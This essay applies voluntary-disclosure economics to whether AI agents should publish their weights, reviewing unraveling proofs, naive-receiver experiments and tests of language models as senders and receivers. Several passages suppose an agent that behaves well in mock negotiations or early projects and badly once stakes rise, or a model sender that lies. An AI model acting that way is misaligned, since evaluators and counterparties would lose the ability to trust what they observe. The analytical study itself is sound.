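# Disclosing AI weights to receivers who cannot analyze them

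## What a receiver must do for voluntary disclosure to work

In voluntary disclosure, a party with private information chooses whether to reveal it when no law requires it to. Economists have studied this choice since about 1980, mostly for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. An AI agent faces a similar choice when it is about to enter a joint project with a counterparty (a firm, a person or another AI agent). It could hand over its weights, the learned numbers that, with the architecture, determine how a neural network responds to any input. The counterparty wants to know the agent's intentions, meaning what it is disposed to pursue across situations, including ones the counterparty hasn't observed. The weights determine most of this, and the agent's instructions and tools determine the rest, so handing over the weights seems to be about the fullest disclosure an agent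 could make. But what the agent gains from it depends on what the counterparty can do with the weights.

In disclosure theory, the agent is the sender, which has private information and chooses whether to disclose it. The counterparty is the receiver, which acts on what the sender does or does not disclose. Often a company holds the weights and decides on the agent's behalf, but the reasoning is the same. A verifiable disclosure is one that the sender can withhold but cannot falsify. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes a sender who can share only the truth but need not share all of it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the standard example of a diamond seller who guarantees a stone's weight in writing, which anyone with a scale can check. Nobody can check a doctor's claim to be the best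 ulcer doctor in the world in the same way, because "best" has no agreed meaning. An agent's assurance that it means well is like the doctor's claim, whereas its weights are like the diamond, provided the counterparty can confirm that the file it received is the one that runs the agent.

Some AI researchers already build on this idea. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) suggests giving AI agents new ways to disclose and verify private information, and cites the economists' result as a reason to expect that rational agents would use them. Open-source game theory studies players that read each other's programs before acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) counts model weights among such programs, alongside source code and company bylaws. Its running example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each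 player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two ordinary players both defect. Programs that can read each other can avoid this outcome. One such program cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Given enough room to search, it cooperates with a copy of itself, and no opponent can exploit it. The paper calls full transparency a strong assumption, because people can often query a deployed model without seeing its weights. Even a player that has the weights must be able to analyze them, and the economists' result depends on a similar ability.

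### The unraveling argument

Suppose a sender has one of five equally likely types, numbered 1 to 5. The receiver makes an offer, such as a price or a share in the project, equal to its estimate of the sender's type. The sender, whatever its type, wants the receiver to believe it is a 5, and can either prove its number at no cost or stay silent.

If all five types stay silent, the receiver's best guess is the average, 3. Types 4 and 5 do better by proving their numbers, so they disclose. Only types 1, 2 and 3 are still silent, and their average is 2, so type 3 discloses. That leaves types 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so type 2 discloses as well. A receiver who meets silence should then conclude that it faces a 1, and type 1 gets the same offer whether it discloses or not. This process is called unraveling. Every type except the worst discloses, because the best members of each silent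 group gain by leaving it. The steps only illustrate the reasoning, and a receiver who has followed it treats silence as a 1 from the start.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) gives a proof that does not go step by step. It concerns a salesman and a buyer, but the same argument applies to the five types. Each type can always prove its number, so none will accept a lower estimate. The receiver's estimates of the five types are therefore at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A receiver who understands how senders behave is also right on average, so the estimates must add up to 15, the sum of the true numbers. If any estimate were above the true number, the total would exceed 15, so every estimate must equal the true number.

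Grossman reached the same conclusion for a monopolist and showed that a seller can't hide low quality behind a vague claim any more than behind silence. In his example, a box may hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. If the seller promises at least six, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The pressure to disclose comes from the buyers' suspicion rather than from competition, so an agent without rivals would feel it as much as an agent with many. The term "unraveling" is slightly older than the two proofs. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification Theory and Practice*, trace it to a labor-market example that Viscusi published in 1978.

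The sender may not welcome the pressure to disclose. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a small game in which an AI knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the AI discloses, because an attacker who sees the proof stays away. If the AI stayed silent, the attacker would assume the defender was weak and launch a major attack, cutting the defender's payoff from 3 to 0. The AI might prefer a policy of always staying silent, but it cannot make that policy credible unless it can commit to it before learning whether the defender is strong or weak.

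Two other standard conditions are that disclosure costs nothing and that the receiver knows the sender has the information. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) relaxes both in one model and finds that a positive cost does not always stop unraveling. An agent that runs on weights cannot plausibly claim to have none, but it is less clear whether it knows what those weights dispose it to do.

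Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that senders may also stay silent if the receiver has only a few possible actions. Suppose the receiver in the five-type example can only accept or refuse a partner, and accepts anyone whose expected type is at least 2.5. If everybody stays silent, the expected type is 3, so the receiver accepts and type 5 has no reason to prove anything. Many dealings between an agent and a counterparty have this yes-or-no form. In other cases, the receiver can use what it learns against the sender. If a buyer proves how much she values a good, a monopolist can charge her exactly that. Ali and colleagues show that equilibria in such settings range from full disclosure to none.

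### Four tasks for the receiver

Dranove and Jin write that unraveling requires consumers to "play their part", and they name three ways consumers can fail: they may pay no attention to what is disclosed, not understand it, or draw a naive conclusion when nothing is disclosed. Weights make a fourth failure important, because a receiver may extract something from a large, obscure file and misjudge how much it has learned. The receiver must therefore notice the disclosure, understand it, draw the right conclusion when nothing is disclosed, and know how far to trust its own reading. It can lack any one of these abilities while having the others.

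The simplest requirement is that the receiver notice the disclosure. Dranove and Jin observe that most people do not know hospital report cards exist. A patient who does not know about them may be able to read a rating, allow for its limits, and distrust a hospital she knew was hiding one, but she still chooses as if nobody had published anything. A receiver who could do the reading or the reasoning but does not give them the attention is usually called inattentive.

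The receiver must understand what is disclosed, and Grossman himself gave an example where this fails. A patient might need four years of medical school before a doctor could explain to her his contribution to the study of ulcers. She can see that he has published, knows she cannot understand the papers, and would wonder about a doctor who refused to list any, but she cannot use the papers to choose between two doctors. Such a patient is a non-reader, someone who sees that something was disclosed but, unlike a reader, cannot extract the relevant fact from it. Grossman excluded such cases by limiting his model to disclosures that cost almost nothing to communicate.

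Restaurant hygiene grades show how receivers can fail to draw inferences from silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports that many restaurants did not post their grades until the law required it, and that receivers in the laboratory were too generous toward senders who disclosed nothing. A diner may look for the grade, know what the grades mean, and have a fair idea of how much one inspection proves, but still assume that a restaurant with no posted grade is about average. She is then a naive receiver, one who treats silence as little or no evidence about what is withheld.

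The receiver must also place the right amount of confidence in its findings. Suppose a firm downloads an agent's weights, runs the model through two hundred mock negotiations and finds no deceit. The firm noticed the disclosure, learned something true from it, and would have been wary if the agent had refused. But if it treats two hundred clean runs as near proof of good intentions, an agent that behaves well in mock negotiations and badly in real ones could exploit it. A firm can also have too little confidence. If its method is sound but it dismisses its own findings, it gives an honest agent no credit for having disclosed.

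The classic models mostly assume these abilities. In Milgrom's game, the buyer must listen to the salesman's report, form a conjecture consistent with it and act on that conjecture. Without this requirement, the game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore reports nothing useful. Milgrom rejected that outcome because it seemed unreasonable for a buyer to ignore even very precise information. His objection is weaker when the buyer cannot understand the information.

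He did model one limited buyer, who can take in only a fixed number of the salesman's pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. This buyer learns less than the whole truth but is not fooled. The buyer's handicap is much milder than the patient's, though, because the buyer understands every item it takes in and knows how many it has not seen. Having senders compete to persuade an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision maker does not generally bring out all the relevant information either, as Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*.

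### The argument against publishing weights

Put together, these points suggest an argument that an agent should keep its weights private when its counterparties are poor analysts:

1. Voluntary disclosure unravels only if receivers are capable: they must notice what a sender discloses, understand it, judge their own understanding and draw the right conclusion from silence.
2. Many of the counterparties that an AI agent meets cannot read its intentions from its weights.
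3. Those counterparties, or others who obtain the weights, can still find the agent's weaknesses.
4. So publishing the weights brings the agent little trust and real exposure.

The first premise comes from the theory above. In the five-type example, type 5 leaves the silent group because the receiver will see that it is a 5. A receiver who cannot read the proofs cannot tell type 5's from type 2's, and so has no basis for offering type 5 more.

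The second premise depends on a difference between weights and ordinary code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes games in which language-model agents exchange source code before play and analyze it, and reports that the best models scored above 85% on a test of game-theoretic reasoning about programs. Source code of that sort has a line that sets the condition for cooperating. A weight file is a very long list of numbers that nobody wrote to be read, and the agent's dispositions are spread through those numbers rather than set in any one line.

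In the third premise, a weakness is an input or situation that can make an agent act against its own interest or that of its principal, the person or organization it acts for. It is at least plausible that the same receiver could find weaknesses and miss intentions, because an attacker needs only one such input, while an intention concerns everything the agent might do. Exploitation is also a danger in older kinds of bargaining, where parties who share private information for evaluation cannot be sure that others will not use it against them. *Conditional Recall* (2025) considers this problem especially acute among AI systems, which can process and exploit information at scale. A better ability to read weights does not remove the danger. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), in a short review of agents that inspect one another's programs, cites work in which the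 ability to simulate an opponent sometimes lowers welfare by making new threats possible.

The conclusion depends on comparing what the sender gains and loses by disclosing. The sender gains trust from readers, the receivers who can tell a well-disposed agent from a badly disposed one. The size of this gain depends on the reader share, r, which is the fraction of receivers who are readers, or the probability that a single receiver is one. The exposure loss, c, is what the sender expects to lose because disclosure helps others find its weaknesses. The argument is that for many agents r is small and c is large.

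## Receivers who infer too little from silence

In the five-type example, a receiver should offer 1 when the sender stays silent, but a naive receiver offers an amount closer to the average of 3. Economists define this mistake in two main ways, and they can use either definition to predict how many senders will stay silent.

### Two definitions of naivety

Eyster and Rabin proposed the first definition in 2005 and called it cursed equilibrium. A cursed player knows how often other players take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others privately know. The size of the error is a number χ between 0 and 1. The player gives weight χ to the idea that others act the same way whatever they know, and the remaining weight to the truth. For a receiver who meets silence, this works out to a simple mixture:

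estimate after silence = χ × (average of all types) + (1 − χ) × (true average of the silent types)

Suppose types 1 and 2 stay silent, so the silent types average 1.5. A receiver with χ = 0 estimates 1.5, a fully cursed receiver with χ = 1 estimates 3, and a receiver with χ = 0.5 estimates 2.25. The error affects only how receivers interpret silence. A receiver who sees proof that the type is 4 still believes it, because no other type could have shown that proof.

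The second definition, level-k reasoning, classifies players by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player responds as well as possible to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. A level-0 sender's choice to disclose doesn't depend on its type, so a level-1 receiver learns nothing from silence and estimates 3. A level-2 sender expects this estimate and discloses a 4 or a 5. If it hides everything else, a level-3 receiver estimates 2. The estimate falls to 1.5 at level 5 and to 1 at level 7. These are the steps of the unraveling argument, and receivers at lower levels stop before reaching its end.

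Jin and colleagues point out that a fully cursed receiver and a level-1 receiver both believe that silence leaves every type equally likely. The two definitions differ for receivers who partly understand what silence implies. A partly cursed receiver pulls every estimate toward the overall average, whereas a level-k receiver reasons correctly for a few steps and then stops.

### How many senders stay silent

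Now let types be spread evenly from 0 to 1. A fraction n of receivers are naive and still estimate the type at the overall average, 1/2, when the sender is silent. The others infer correctly. Every receiver offers its estimate, disclosure is free, and the sender does not know which kind of receiver it faces.

Senders below some cutoff t stay silent and those above it disclose. The silent types then average t/2, which is what a sophisticated receiver offers them. A silent sender can therefore expect n/2 + (1 − n)t/2. A sender exactly at the cutoff would receive t by disclosing, and must be indifferent between the two:

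t = n/2 + (1 − n)t/2

Collecting the terms in t gives t(1 + n) = n, so t = n/(1 + n).

If no receiver is naive, t is 0 and every sender discloses. If half are naive, the bottom third of senders stay silent. If all are naive, t is 1/2, and the top half disclose because receivers assume a silent sender is average. The result is the same if every receiver is cursed to the degree χ = n, since the sender cares only about the average offer.

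Sophisticated receivers partly protect naive ones. A naive receiver overestimates the average silent sender by (1 − t)/2. This error is largest when few other receivers are naive, because then only the worst senders hide, but silence is also rare then. Averaged over all encounters, the overestimate is n/(2(1 + n)²), which rises from 0 when almost no receivers are naive to about 0.11 when half are and 0.125 when all are.

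For an AI agent, the type could be how well disposed it is toward a counterparty. If counterparties could read its weights, a better-disposed agent than average would gain by publishing them even if every counterparty inferred nothing from silence. Such naivety mainly protects the worst-disposed agents. It matters more in yes-or-no dealings, where a naive counterparty may accept every silent agent, so that even the best-disposed agent gains nothing by publishing.

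### The Harvard experiment

Jin and colleagues turned the five-type example into a laboratory game at Harvard Business School, where 324 subjects each played 45 rounds. Each round, a computer paired subjects anonymously, drew a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to the sender. The sender could report the number or skip, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number in steps of one half and earned 110 − 20|number − guess|^1.4 points, so a closer guess earned more. The sender earned 110 − 20|5 − guess|^1.4 points, and therefore earned more the higher the guess, whatever the number was. Subjects saw these payoffs in a table.

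The design made other failures by the receiver unlikely. The instructions made clear that a blank message meant the sender had chosen to skip. Each report was a single number, unlike the complex reports that Jin, Luca and Martin studied in a separate experiment.

In one group, 114 subjects kept the same role throughout and got no feedback between rounds. In a second, 120 subjects switched roles at random, also without feedback. In the third, 90 subjects switched roles and saw, after each round, the secret number, whether the sender had reported it, the guess and their own payoff.

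Across all three groups, senders reported more than 90% of 4s and 5s and more than 80% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s and 11.0% of 1s. In the theory, senders should report every 2 and may either report or withhold a 1. When senders withheld a number, receivers guessed too high on average. Without feedback, the average guess was 2.24 in the fixed-role group and 2.28 in the switching group, while the withheld numbers averaged 1.73 and 1.80. With feedback, the average guess was 1.90, against a true average of 1.68.

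The senders seem to have known this. After the 45 rounds, the experimenters asked them what receivers had guessed on average after silence. Those without feedback answered 2.27 and 2.14, close to the truth, and more than 85% of senders' choices were consistent with their stated beliefs. Jin and colleagues conclude that withholding was a sound response to the receivers' behavior. A sender with a 2 gained little by withholding, though, because receivers who saw a reported 2 also guessed a little high, at 2.20 to 2.24.

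Receivers' beliefs were less accurate. Without feedback, they thought that senders had reported 27% or 28% of 2s, when the true figures were 42% and 43%. They also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. Such beliefs lead a receiver to overestimate how often a blank message hides a 2 or a 3, and receivers' guesses closely followed their beliefs. Cursed equilibrium describes this error, in which receivers underestimate how much disclosure depends on the number.

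The subjects who switched roles also reasoned well as senders and naively as receivers, perhaps because the receiver's task is harder. A sender compares one known number with the receiver's likely guess, whereas a receiver has to imagine each number the sender might have held and work out whether the sender would have disclosed it.

Random guessing and generosity to the sender could not account for receivers' high guesses after silence. Jin and colleagues estimated both tendencies from rounds in which the number was on the screen, and found random guessing in 5% to 11% of decisions and generosity in about 4%. When the model also allowed for naivety, its average prediction error fell from more than 1.2 to less than 0.25. Risk aversion does not explain much either, since it should raise the best guess by less than a tenth of a point.

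It is harder to estimate how naive the receivers were. In the fixed-role group, the estimated weight on the fully naive belief is between 4% and 59%. The range is wide because receivers guessed in half steps, so each guess fits a range of beliefs. With feedback, the weight is at most 14%. Applying the mixture formula above to the average guesses is cruder and gives about 40% without feedback and 16% with it. Those figures are probably too high, because random guesses also average 3. They do fit the senders' behavior, since a 2 in the five-type example gains by hiding among the 1s if more than a third of receivers are naive.

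Most individual receivers came close to either seeing through silence or taking it at face value, so a model with separate naive and sophisticated receivers describes them better than one in which everybody is slightly cursed. Accordingly, Jin and colleagues write in the version published in 2021 that many receivers are too trusting, whereas the 2018 revision, the source of the pooled figures above, described receivers in general that way.

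Raising the stakes did not help receivers. When 57 of them made one more guess for ten times the usual payoff, they lost about the same share of their possible earnings as before, while senders given the same chance made smaller errors. The overestimate also appeared in a game with ten numbers instead of five. In the online appendix to the 2021 article, Jin and colleagues report that 212 further subjects at New York University overestimated silent senders' numbers by 0.45, compared with 0.48 in the matching Harvard sessions.

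### Advice, familiar settings and a second attribute

An abstract game about secret numbers might make people look more naive than they are, because real buyers can ask a friend and are familiar with the setting. Montero and Sheth, in *Naivety about hidden information*, tested whether advice and a familiar setting matter with 303 subjects at the University of Nottingham. Each sender faced two receivers for 30 rounds without feedback. In one treatment, the receivers could chat for up to a minute before guessing. In another, the sender played a restaurant owner who decided whether to display a food hygiene rating, and the receivers played customers.

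Neither change made a significant difference. The average guess after silence was 2.26 in the baseline, 2.23 with chat and 2.19 with the restaurant story, while the true averages were 1.96, 1.96 and 1.82. The experimenters also paid receivers for accurate beliefs, which the Harvard team had not done, but the beliefs were still too favorable to silent senders.

The result for chat is the less reliable of the two. Receivers sent messages in only 44% of rounds, so many guesses in that treatment were made without advice. In an earlier version, Montero and Sheth (2019) also corrected for the uneven draw of numbers, and the overestimate with chat fell to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. With six sessions per treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from advice.

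The Nottingham senders also made mistakes. They hid roughly a third of their 3s, even though a sender with a 3 could expect a guess of about 3 by revealing it and about 2.2 by hiding it. Naive receivers cannot explain this, because hiding a 3 lost money even against the receivers these senders faced. So senders would still hide some numbers they should reveal, even if receivers understood silence perfectly.

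A receiver might also find silence easier to interpret when the sender discloses something else. If a firm reports its sales in New York but not in Boston, readers may wonder about Boston. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested this idea on 120 subjects at the University of Maryland. Half played the usual game with one number. The others played with two independently drawn numbers, and the sender could reveal both, either or neither. In theory, the second number should not increase disclosure, and a sender who reveals only one number must be hiding a 1.

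When senders had two numbers, the share of bad numbers (1s and 2s) that they disclosed rose from 16.5% to 33.4%. Their stated beliefs show that they did this because they expected receivers to be more suspicious of a missing number when the other was disclosed. But receivers did not become more suspicious. In both versions, they guessed close to 3 when a number was not disclosed, although the disclosure rates imply that the hidden numbers averaged less than 2.

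The table gives the percentage of each number that senders disclosed at the three universities.

| Experiment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, fixed roles, no feedback | 11.0 | 42.0 | 81.8 | 94.5 | 96.8 |
| Harvard, switching roles, feedback | 11.2 | 50.2 | 84.8 | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| Nottingham, baseline | 8.4 | 27.4 | 63.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| Maryland, one number | 5.9 | 29.1 | 72.5 | 91.7 | 94.6 |
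| Maryland, two numbers | 15.7 | 51.2 | 76.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 |

An agent that publishes its weights but keeps its instructions private is in a similar position to the sender with two numbers. If its counterparties resemble the Maryland receivers, they will not hold the missing instructions against it.

### Films and restaurants

Film distributors sometimes keep a film from critics until the day it opens. According to a summary by Jin and colleagues, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found in 2012 that distributors do this with their weaker films, and that audiences do not fully infer the lower quality. This resembles the laboratory game fairly well, because everybody knows the distributor has seen the film and could have shown it to critics.

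The evidence on restaurants is more mixed. Food businesses in England may choose whether to display their hygiene ratings. Montero and Sheth cite an official survey from October 2019 in which 62% of respondents associated a missing rating sticker with poor hygiene. Another 17% thought the business had not been inspected, and 9% thought the owner had not got round to putting the sticker up. Most people therefore treat a missing rating as bad news, at least when asked about it. The survey does not show whether they are pessimistic enough, or whether they think about missing ratings when choosing where to eat. The 17% are not necessarily naive, since a new restaurant may not have a rating yet.

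### What feedback and competition change

Some early experiments did find unraveling. In 1989 Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey studied a laboratory market in which sellers could disclose an asset's quality to competing buyers. Both the quality of the undisclosed assets and the prices buyers paid for them unraveled. If markets work this way, the Harvard results might only show how people behave in an artificial two-person game.

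But unraveling in these markets took time. Farina and Leccese write that buyers in the same experiment were too trusting at first and that the gap closed as they learned. Competition between buyers might not help at the start. The most optimistic bidder wins an auction, so a seller who hides a bad asset sells it to the most naive buyer. But competition may help the most naive buyers learn, because whoever overpays takes the loss. Jin and colleagues add that auctions, particularly those in which the winner pays its own bid, introduce other biases, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from what buyers infer from silence.

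Feedback seems to matter more than competition, because the Harvard game approached unraveling with feedback alone. In the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 1.50 after silence, when the true average was 1.46. Receivers in the fixed-role group without feedback still guessed 2.18, when the true average was 1.59. Competition between senders did not produce full disclosure in an experiment by Sheth (2021), cited by Farina and Leccese, in which receivers compared two rival senders. No experiment described here varies competition and feedback separately, so the comparison is only suggestive.

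Receivers with feedback learned mainly from finding out that they had guessed too high. They then lowered their next guess after silence by about 0.4 to 0.5 more than receivers who had made the same mistake in the fixed-role group without feedback. However, they apparently learned to guess low when the message was blank without learning why. At the end they still believed that senders had reported 32% of 2s, when the true figure was 50%. In the abstract of an earlier revision, Jin, Luca and Martin concluded that feedback had corrected behavior without reducing the underlying naivety. Li and Schipper (2018) similarly found that subjects had trouble applying what they had learned with one range of numbers to another.

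Statistics helped receivers less than experience did. After the 45 rounds, subjects in the two switching groups saw how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, which is all a receiver needs to calculate the right guess. Their guesses did not improve significantly over the next five rounds, and if anything rose. An article on VoxEU, a website where economists write about policy, had recommended this kind of summary based on the 2015 draft, but the 2018 revision does not support it.

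For these reasons Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work for the crunchiness of a breakfast cereal and to fail for the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. An agent's intentions seem more like the cleanliness of the kitchen. A badly disposed agent may behave well through many projects until one offers something worth taking, so the counterparty's early feedback is falsely reassuring. Receivers in the laboratory also learned the number after every round, while a counterparty that turns silent agents away learns nothing about them. Voluntary disclosure is more likely to work for a firm that makes thousands of small deals with agents and can soon check how each one turned out.

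### Language models as receivers

The counterparty may itself be an AI agent built on a language model. A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that directly tested whether such models infer too little from silence. In such a test, a model would play the receiver in a verifiable disclosure game and estimate the number a sender withheld.

The closest evidence is about what models reveal and what they infer from words. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2026) had models play the party game The Chameleon. Three of the four players know a secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, has only a list of 16 words that includes it. Each player says one word related to the secret, and then all four vote on who the chameleon is. The three informed players win only if they identify the chameleon and it then fails to guess the secret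 word.

With GPT-5 as the chameleon, the informed models won between 0% and 6% of their games. They could have won 23% by giving the same answer whatever the secret word was. GPT-5 did worst in the informed role: it identified the chameleon in 64% of games, more often than any other model, but won none of them because its hints revealed the word every time. Karabag and colleagues conclude that the models, all released in 2025 or earlier, reveal too much to players whose identity they do not know.

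Every player in this game has to speak, so the results do not measure how a model interprets silence. They suggest that models might disclose more than human senders, for a reason unrelated to what they expect receivers to infer. They also show that a model can infer well from what others say, as GPT-5 did when it played the chameleon. This skill may not extend to what others leave unsaid, since the Harvard subjects were good at one half of their own game and poor at the other.

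The Harvard game would be easy to run on language models, but the results would need careful interpretation. The unraveling argument is probably in their training data, so a model that guesses 1 after every silence may just be repeating it. That guess would also be too low if senders behave as people do, because the numbers hidden at Harvard averaged about 1.7. Unlike the naive receiver, a counterparty that applied the theory too strictly would infer too much from silence. It would treat an agent that kept its weights private for fear of exploitation as the worst type.

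## Receivers who overlook or cannot understand what is disclosed

Even a receiver that interprets silence correctly may learn nothing from a disclosure, because it doesn't examine the disclosure or can't understand it. Attention is limited, so examining one thing means giving up another. A purchasing manager who skips a supplier's forty-page safety report could read it by putting off other work that afternoon, and probably would if the contract were large enough. Understanding requires ability, which a receiver may lack no matter how much it spends. The same manager could study the weights of the supplier's AI agent for a year without learning what the agent intends. The two limits overlap somewhat, because a rich firm can hire people who know more than it does, but hiring doesn't help when nobody has the necessary skill.

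A shorter or more prominent disclosure helps a receiver who might overlook it, but not one who cannot understand the information. Limited attention and limited understanding also change which senders choose to disclose.

### Disclosures that receivers overlook

Accountants and regulators have long fought over where in a financial report a number should appear. If investors paid full attention, the fight would make little sense, because a cost in a footnote is as public as a cost subtracted from earnings. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2002), in *Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting*, explain it by supposing that only some investors attend to any given item. An inattentive investor puts a simple value in the item's place, for example by treating a footnoted cost as zero, and otherwise reasons correctly. The market price is then a weighted average:

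price = κ × (value according to inattentive investors) + (1 − κ) × (value according to attentive investors)

The weight κ grows with the fraction of investors who are inattentive. Suppose a firm would be worth 100 without a cost of 20 that it reveals only in a footnote, so it is actually worth 80. If κ is a quarter, the price is 85. Attentive investors stop selling before the price falls to 80 because betting against the others is risky, and because the inattentive investors, who think the firm is worth 100, keep buying at 85.

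Moving the cost from the footnote into the earnings figure would lower the price without adding any information. Hirshleifer and Teoh apply this reasoning to "pro forma" earnings, from which a company can leave out costs it considers exceptional. They cite a report in *The Economist* that the Nasdaq 100 companies announced pro forma profits of $19.1 billion for three quarters in which their official filings showed a loss of $82.3 billion. Their model predicts that such announcements make investors too optimistic but can also make prices more accurate, because some of the excluded costs really are exceptional.

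That model concerns information that is already public. Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2004), in *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention*, ask what a sender will disclose if it knows that part of its audience is not paying attention. A share αD of receivers notice a disclosure, and a share αW notice when nothing is disclosed and draw the right conclusion. Everyone else goes on believing that the sender is average. The model assumes αD is larger than αW because people notice events more readily than non-events.

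Let types again be spread evenly from 0 to 1, with senders below a cutoff t staying silent. A sender at the cutoff can expect an estimate of (1 − αD)/2 + αD·t if it discloses and (1 − αW)/2 + αW·t/2 if it does not. Setting these equal gives

t = (αD − αW) / (2αD − αW)

If every receiver notices disclosures, αD is 1 and the formula reduces to n/(1 + n), the cutoff when a fraction n of receivers are naive.

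The two kinds of neglect have opposite effects on how many senders stay silent. When αD is 0.9 and αW is 0.5, the bottom 31% of senders stay silent. If fewer receivers think about silence, so that αW falls to 0.2, the silent share rises to 44%. If instead fewer receivers notice disclosures, so that αD falls to 0.6 while αW stays at 0.5, the silent share drops to 14%. It drops because the sender at the cutoff is below average, and receivers who overlook its disclosure assume it is average. Disclosing therefore hurts that sender less when fewer receivers notice.

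A high disclosure rate is therefore poor evidence that receivers know much. If αD and αW are both 0.1, the formula gives a cutoff of 0, so every sender discloses even though nine in ten receivers learn nothing.

These results assume that disclosure itself has no downside for the sender. If it does have one, the sender at the cutoff may be above average. Such a sender is worse off when receivers overlook its disclosure, so neglect makes it less willing to disclose. An agent that risks being exploited after it publishes its weights may well be in this position.

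Some evidence from stock markets fits the model. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite work by DellaVigna and Pollet, who found that share prices react less to earnings announced on a Friday and catch up over the following weeks. Firms are also much more likely to announce bad news on Fridays. They have to publish their earnings, so they can choose only when to do it, but the pattern suggests that they know when investors aren't paying attention.

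### Why required disclosure can make beliefs less accurate

In this model, if there is only one thing to disclose, forcing more senders to disclose it makes beliefs more accurate. A study of salad dressing by Mathios, which Hirshleifer and colleagues describe, provides a real example. Before the United States required fat content on labels in the 1990s, mostly low-fat brands printed it. Once every brand had to, the fattier dressings lost market share. Shoppers had evidently not inferred the fat content from the missing label, but enough of them read the new labels to affect sales.

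Receivers may overlook a disclosure when several compete for their attention. Hirshleifer and colleagues model two unrelated subjects, each with its own sender, and receivers who can attend to only one subject. If neither sender discloses, each receiver picks a subject at random. If only one discloses, attention to the other subject falls to (1 − s)/2, where s is the disclosure's salience, between 0 and 1. If both disclose with equal salience, attention splits evenly between the subjects.

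Suppose s is 0.8. With no rules, the formulas imply that the bottom 38% of senders stay silent on each subject. If a regulator then makes everyone disclose on subject A, receivers look at A more. Fewer of them wonder why a sender on subject B has said nothing, so the share of senders who stay silent on B rises to 44%.

The mean squared error of the audience's average belief falls from 0.030 to 0.009 for A but rises from 0.030 to 0.046 for B. Overall, the rule is still an improvement if the two subjects matter equally, but it does harm if B matters more than about 1.4 times as much as A.

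Hirshleifer and colleagues also show that stricter rules on both subjects at once can reduce accuracy. In the same example, lowering both cutoffs from 0.38 to 0.2 raises the error on each subject by about 3%, because the extra disclosures distract receivers from each other. Requiring everyone to disclose everything lowers the error by almost a third. The case against mandates is therefore narrower than the claim that more disclosure can hurt, since the harm in this example comes from a partial requirement or one that covers the less important subject.

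In most of the model, salience determines what receivers pay attention to. In a further version, receivers decide in advance how to divide a fixed amount of attention among disclosures, silences and an unrelated task, and the main results still hold. If disclosures take more effort to follow, receivers give them less attention and more senders disclose, for the same reason as before. A receiver who divides its attention sensibly can still end up poorly informed, because attention is also useful for other tasks.

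A counterparty that deals with AI agents also has limited attention. If a law required agents to publish their weights, the counterparty might give those files scrutiny that would otherwise have gone to an agent's instructions or its record in earlier projects. The loss would be greater the more the counterparty could have learned from those other sources.

### Language models with a limited number of checks

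*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests language models on a problem of this kind, using a game called MixTalk in which one model plays the sender and another the receiver. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each scored from 0 to 4. It chooses which scores to state, may lie about them, and adds a short written statement in support. The receiver then estimates every score, including those the sender left out.

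The receiver has tools that can check half of the facts. Depending on the version, it is limited to 2 to 4 checks when there are 12 facts and 3 to 8 when there are 24. Each check reduces its payoff, and some tools are unreliable. If a fully reliable check exposes a lie, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion in that round. Each claim also reduces the sender's payoff, so the sender may leave out a fact just to avoid that penalty.

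Five models, all released in 2025, played both roles, with 90 rounds for each pairing. The table shows their results as receivers. Accuracy measures how close their estimates came to the truth, and the payoff is accuracy minus the deduction for checking, apart from rounding.

| Receiver | Accuracy, 12 facts | Checking cost | Payoff | Accuracy, 24 facts | Checking cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
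| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.02 |

The models were about equally accurate but differed in how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini, which came last by a wide margin, estimated the facts nearly as well as the others but paid over three times as much for checks as GPT-5-mini.

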